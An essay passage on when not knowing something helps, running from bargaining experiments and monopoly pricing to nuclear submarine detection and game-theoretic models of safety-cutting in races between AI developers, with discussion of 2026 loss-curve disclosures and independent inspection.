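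Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows more generally that making information about a worker's performance easier to obtain can weaken incentives, because it makes a commitment not to renegotiate less credible. The drawback of keeping a distance is that, in the example, the employer dismisses a capable and hard-working employee one time in five because she was unlucky. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that restricting the flow of information can strengthen a worker's incentive to reveal what she knows.

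#### Buyers who learn only part of what a product is worth

A buyer can also get a lower price by limiting what he learns about a product. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) study a seller who sets the price knowing how well informed the buyer is, but not what he has learned. They find that the buyer does best by learning some, but not all, of what he could about the product.

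Suppose a product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be worth 120 or zero to the buyer. If he will know its value, the seller charges 120. If he won't know it, he will pay up to the average of 60, so she charges 60. He gains nothing in either case.

Now suppose the buyer uses a test that identifies half of the good products and never passes a bad one. A quarter of all products pass, and he knows that those are worth 120. The rest are worth 40 on average. The seller could charge 120 and sell a quarter of the time, for an expected 30, or charge 40 and always sell. She charges 40, and the buyer expects to gain 20.

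If the buyer secretly knew the exact value and the price stayed at 40, his expected gain would double to 40, so here too he must be able to prove that he has not looked further. *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (2026) finds in a related model that when the buyer has the information that benefits him most, the price is low enough that a sale always takes place.

### When offers are hard to see

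In the division game, the second mover makes a claim of her own. If she can only accept or refuse, not seeing the offer clearly may gain her nothing and ruin the deal. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who demands an amount from a surplus and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of the demand. If she accepts, she gets whatever is left, which is a loss if he demanded more than the whole surplus. If she refuses, both get nothing.

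In every equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant demands exactly the whole surplus. If he demanded less, she would accept regardless of her signal, so he would want to demand more. Because he leaves her nothing, she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the equilibrium with the fewest refusals, she refuses when the signal is above some cutoff.

The cutoff must make him unwilling to demand even more. Let the surplus be 1 and let *F* be the chance that she accepts a demand of *x*. He expects *xF*, so for each unit he adds to a demand, he gains *F* and loses *x* times the rate at which *F* falls. The gain and loss must be equal at *x* = 1. If the signal is the true demand plus normally distributed noise, she refuses about 4.5% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 30% when it is 0.5. If the signal is too uninformative, she always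 refuses.

The responder gets nothing however well she sees the demand, and the claimant loses the deals she refuses. Both would be better off if he could demand slightly less and prove it. Telling her that he has done so does not help, because he would say the same after a larger demand.

Wolitzky's result is closer to Schelling's bargaining by letter when the parties take turns making demands. In the equilibria he selects, a player does better when the opponent sees her demands more clearly and she sees the opponent's less clearly. His example is a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear offers and whose chief executive is too busy to pay much attention to counteroffers.

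Losing track of the negotiation can have a similar effect. Wittbrodt (2025), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, shows that bargainers who cannot tell what stage the talks have reached can credibly refuse last-minute ultimatums, which leads the other side to make concessions earlier. In some equilibria, though, their refusals delay agreement.

### What negotiators can take from the experiments

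The Copenhagen results suggest that a negotiator who expects an aggressive first offer can benefit from proposing that both sides submit sealed figures at the same time. This works best if one division is obvious to both sides. A sum of money has a midpoint, but a contract covering price, delivery dates and warranties may not, and without one the two sides are much more likely to make incompatible demands.

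In both experiments, software enforced the ignorance and, when the design called for it, truthfully informed the other player. Outside the laboratory, negotiators have to prove their ignorance themselves. The Copenhagen participants also had 15 rounds to learn with immediate feedback, which few people get when negotiating a deal, and those who had earned more by not looking were more likely to choose ignorance again.

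The stakes in both experiments were small. The 100 points in each Copenhagen round were worth about $3.60, and a Cologne responder who refused an unfair offer gave up €1. If the unfair offer were worth €10,000, she might accept it whatever the proposer knew, and his ignorance would gain him nothing. The commitment mechanism does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish, so it is more likely to work at higher stakes, though neither experiment tested this.

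What the negotiator doesn't know also matters. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982) in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew the other side was unaware of how much money there was to divide. A negotiator who doesn't know the total can't tell a fair offer from a poor one, and an opponent who knows this can take advantage of it.

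## Arms races and races between AI developers

In the division game, the second mover's ignorance worked as a commitment because the first mover knew of it. Rivals in an arms race can also gain when none of them knows a particular fact, but this doesn't require anyone to stand firm. They gain because knowing the fact would make a dangerous act worth trying.

### Submarines and inspectors

A submarine carrying nuclear missiles deters attack because an attacker cannot find it and so cannot prevent it from retaliating. On page 238, Schelling suggests that both superpowers should hope the problem of detecting submarines proves insoluble.

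Suppose peace is worth 0 to each of two states. If neither can find the other's submarines, a first strike brings retaliation and each loses 100, so neither has a reason to strike. If both can find them, the attacker loses only 10 and the state it attacks loses 100. Each still prefers peace, but a state that thinks its chance of being attacked is above 10% does better to strike first. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes an attack more likely.

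If only one state can find the other's submarines, the danger is closer to extortion. If that state carried out a threat, it would lose 10 and its victim would lose 100.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts worry advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

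Schelling's second example, on pages 243 and 244, is inspection that reveals too much about a temporary weakness. A rival may know that a state's bombers are sometimes grounded for repairs, but it cannot choose a good moment to attack unless it knows when they are grounded. A thorough inspector would give it that information.

Elsewhere, Schelling wants the two sides to know more, as with Szilard's proposal to give foreign spies immunity. Another case is war by mistake (pages 246 to 250), which better information can prevent. In the example above, good evidence that no attack is coming brings a frightened state's estimate of the chance of attack back below 10%.

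These positions are consistent because they concern different kinds of information. Knowing where a rival's weapons are, or when they are out of action, makes a first strike more rewarding, while knowing that the rival is not preparing to attack makes one less necessary. Unfortunately, the same inspection may reveal both, since an inspector who can see that nobody is loading the bombers at an airbase can probably also see which of them cannot fly.

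### A model of an AI race

The claim that information makes an AI race more dangerous comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

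The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

#### If nobody knows any capability

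Suppose the teams do not know even their own capabilities. They are then all in the same position, and in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.

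The developer loses *ε*/*n*, because its AI is now less likely to work in the 1 in *n* races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the disaster risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

#### If teams know capabilities

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

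If all capabilities are public, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to accept a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so it could expect at most *s* − *Δ* from winning. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

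The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability only | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| All capabilities | 5/12 | 0.73 |

In the first example, uninformed teams choose complete safety. Teams that know only their own capability *x* choose safety *s* = *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3. When everything is public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and averages only 7/12 because close races are common.

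In the second example, enmity is lower and skill matters much less. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 0.4, chooses a safety level of only 0.27 if it knows just its own capability, and the winner's safety averages only 0.18. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is twice its lead, which averages 0.27. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but their analysis acknowledges that public information can be safer than private information, as it is here. The safest of the three cases is always the one in which no team knows any capability, including its own.

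#### Why the teams would not stay ignorant

The teams themselves do worse when they are informed. In the first example, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 with no information, 0.33 if each knows only its own capability, and 0.29 if all capabilities are public. They would all gain from a binding agreement not to learn their capabilities.

Each team would also gain by secretly measuring its own capability while the other remains uninformed and completely safe. If the result *x* is below 1, the team can improve its chances by cutting safety to (*x* + 1)/2. This raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.52 and the disaster risk from zero to about 4%. As in the card game, the players stay ignorant only if something stops them from looking.

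Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case by arguing that nobody in 2013 knew how hard AI was to build, so teams were in effect ignorant of their own ability to build it. Developers now test their AI models constantly and can forecast a model's strength partway through training. For them, the relevant comparison is between private and public information, and the result of that comparison in Armstrong and colleagues' race model varies from case to case.

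### When public information is safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still finish first. They keep the rest of the model for two states but make a state's chance of winning 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 1, however small the lead, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

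States that learn they are far apart in capability take fewer risks, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but states that learn they are close take more. For *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

The switch happens because close rivals react strongly to how decisive a small lead is. If the smallest lead wins outright, a state level with its rival can turn a tie into a victory by giving up a little safety, and its rival can do the same. If luck plays a large part, giving up that safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, and both rivals quickly become more careful as *m* falls. Under private information, much of the risk comes from weak states that don't know how they compare, and these states become more careful more slowly. For every value of *m*, having no information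 is no riskier than having private information.

Decisiveness is not the whole story, however. Even if the smallest lead wins outright, public information can be safer, as the second column of the table shows. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, it is safer whenever *μ* is below 5/3 and riskier above that. The general threshold for *e* up to about 0.62 is

*μ* = ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

With higher enmity the switch comes at a lower *μ* than this formula gives. At *e* = 1, public and private information are equally risky up to *μ* = 1, and public information is riskier beyond it. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print the formula with (1 + *e*)³, but the risks derived by Armstrong and colleagues give a square. The cube would wrongly make public information the safer kind in the first column of the table.)

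#### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with twentieth-century cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented much of this build-up. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

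Their example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, whose launch in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival. Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, then hurried the American satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

These cases are better evidence about when states hurry than about when they become careless. Missile counts do not measure skipped precautions. The missile race also began with a false boast, so it shows the danger of bad information at least as much as the danger of secrecy. In South Africa's case, secrecy may have mattered less than the fact that no neighbour could compete.

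### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a simplified race. The study analysed 338 online participants, each paired with a rival and playing as a company. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize.

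A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk in a separate test did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

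The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

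Players in the experiment always saw their rival's last action, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the rival's progress would have made them play more safely. The imitation effect gives some reason to think that visibility matters, but a player who cannot see a rival's choices might assume the rival is taking risks. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

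### What AI developers tell each other

AI developers began to face this problem publicly in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers call this measure perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. He acknowledged that publishing the figures helps competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on the measure, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

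The figures let every rival calculate how fast OpenAI's loss was falling. Within two days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) had done so in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that the loss was falling about seven times faster than it had from 2022 through 2025.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the plan would require developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

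Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve "in kind". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts also reveal three unreleased models, and that the one from November is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model. Pachocki's disclosure thus prompted a second one in under two weeks, and OpenAI now knows more about how quickly its rival is moving.

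However, neither company has yet revealed the size of the gap. Each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, which leaves *Δ* unknown in the race model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants every developer to publish scores, ideally ones that can be compared between models.

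The two aims conflict because developers need a common scale to tell whether a rival has crossed a common limit. But that scale also lets each developer see how close its rivals are. Publishing the scores may calm the race if the developers are far apart, but it may intensify the race if they are close and a small lead is likely to be decisive. A small lead could well be decisive if AI systems speed up the building of their successors, though some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly.

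Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to put more effort into that stage, where loss would not measure their progress. The developers would then have revealed something to their rivals without gaining much assurance in return.

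#### Letting an inspector look

A developer can show its evidence to an outsider instead of to its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early trial of this. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, and kept the right to redact what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

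Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. The evaluators would verify figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

This is the same as the airbase problem, but it is more likely to be solved because an inspector can report that a developer is under a limit without saying by how much. Rivals then have to trust the inspector, which may be difficult when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

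The race models leave out a drawback of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that it can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements, but their model contains no agreements. The model does suggest how much a better relationship might help. In the first example, if enmity fell from 1 to 0.5 and all capabilities stayed public, the disaster risk would drop from 42% to 23%. Hiding the capabilities without reducing enmity would lower it only to 33%.

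A successful limit would also stop developers at the same threshold, so they would all know that their capabilities were similar, even if the inspector never published a score. In the model with public information, a gap of zero is the most dangerous case, because a developer with no lead takes no precautions. If one developer then broke the agreement, or the others suspected that it had, the race would restart from a near-tie. Requiring safeguards before each increase in capability reduces this danger only if developers cannot drop them when the race resumes.
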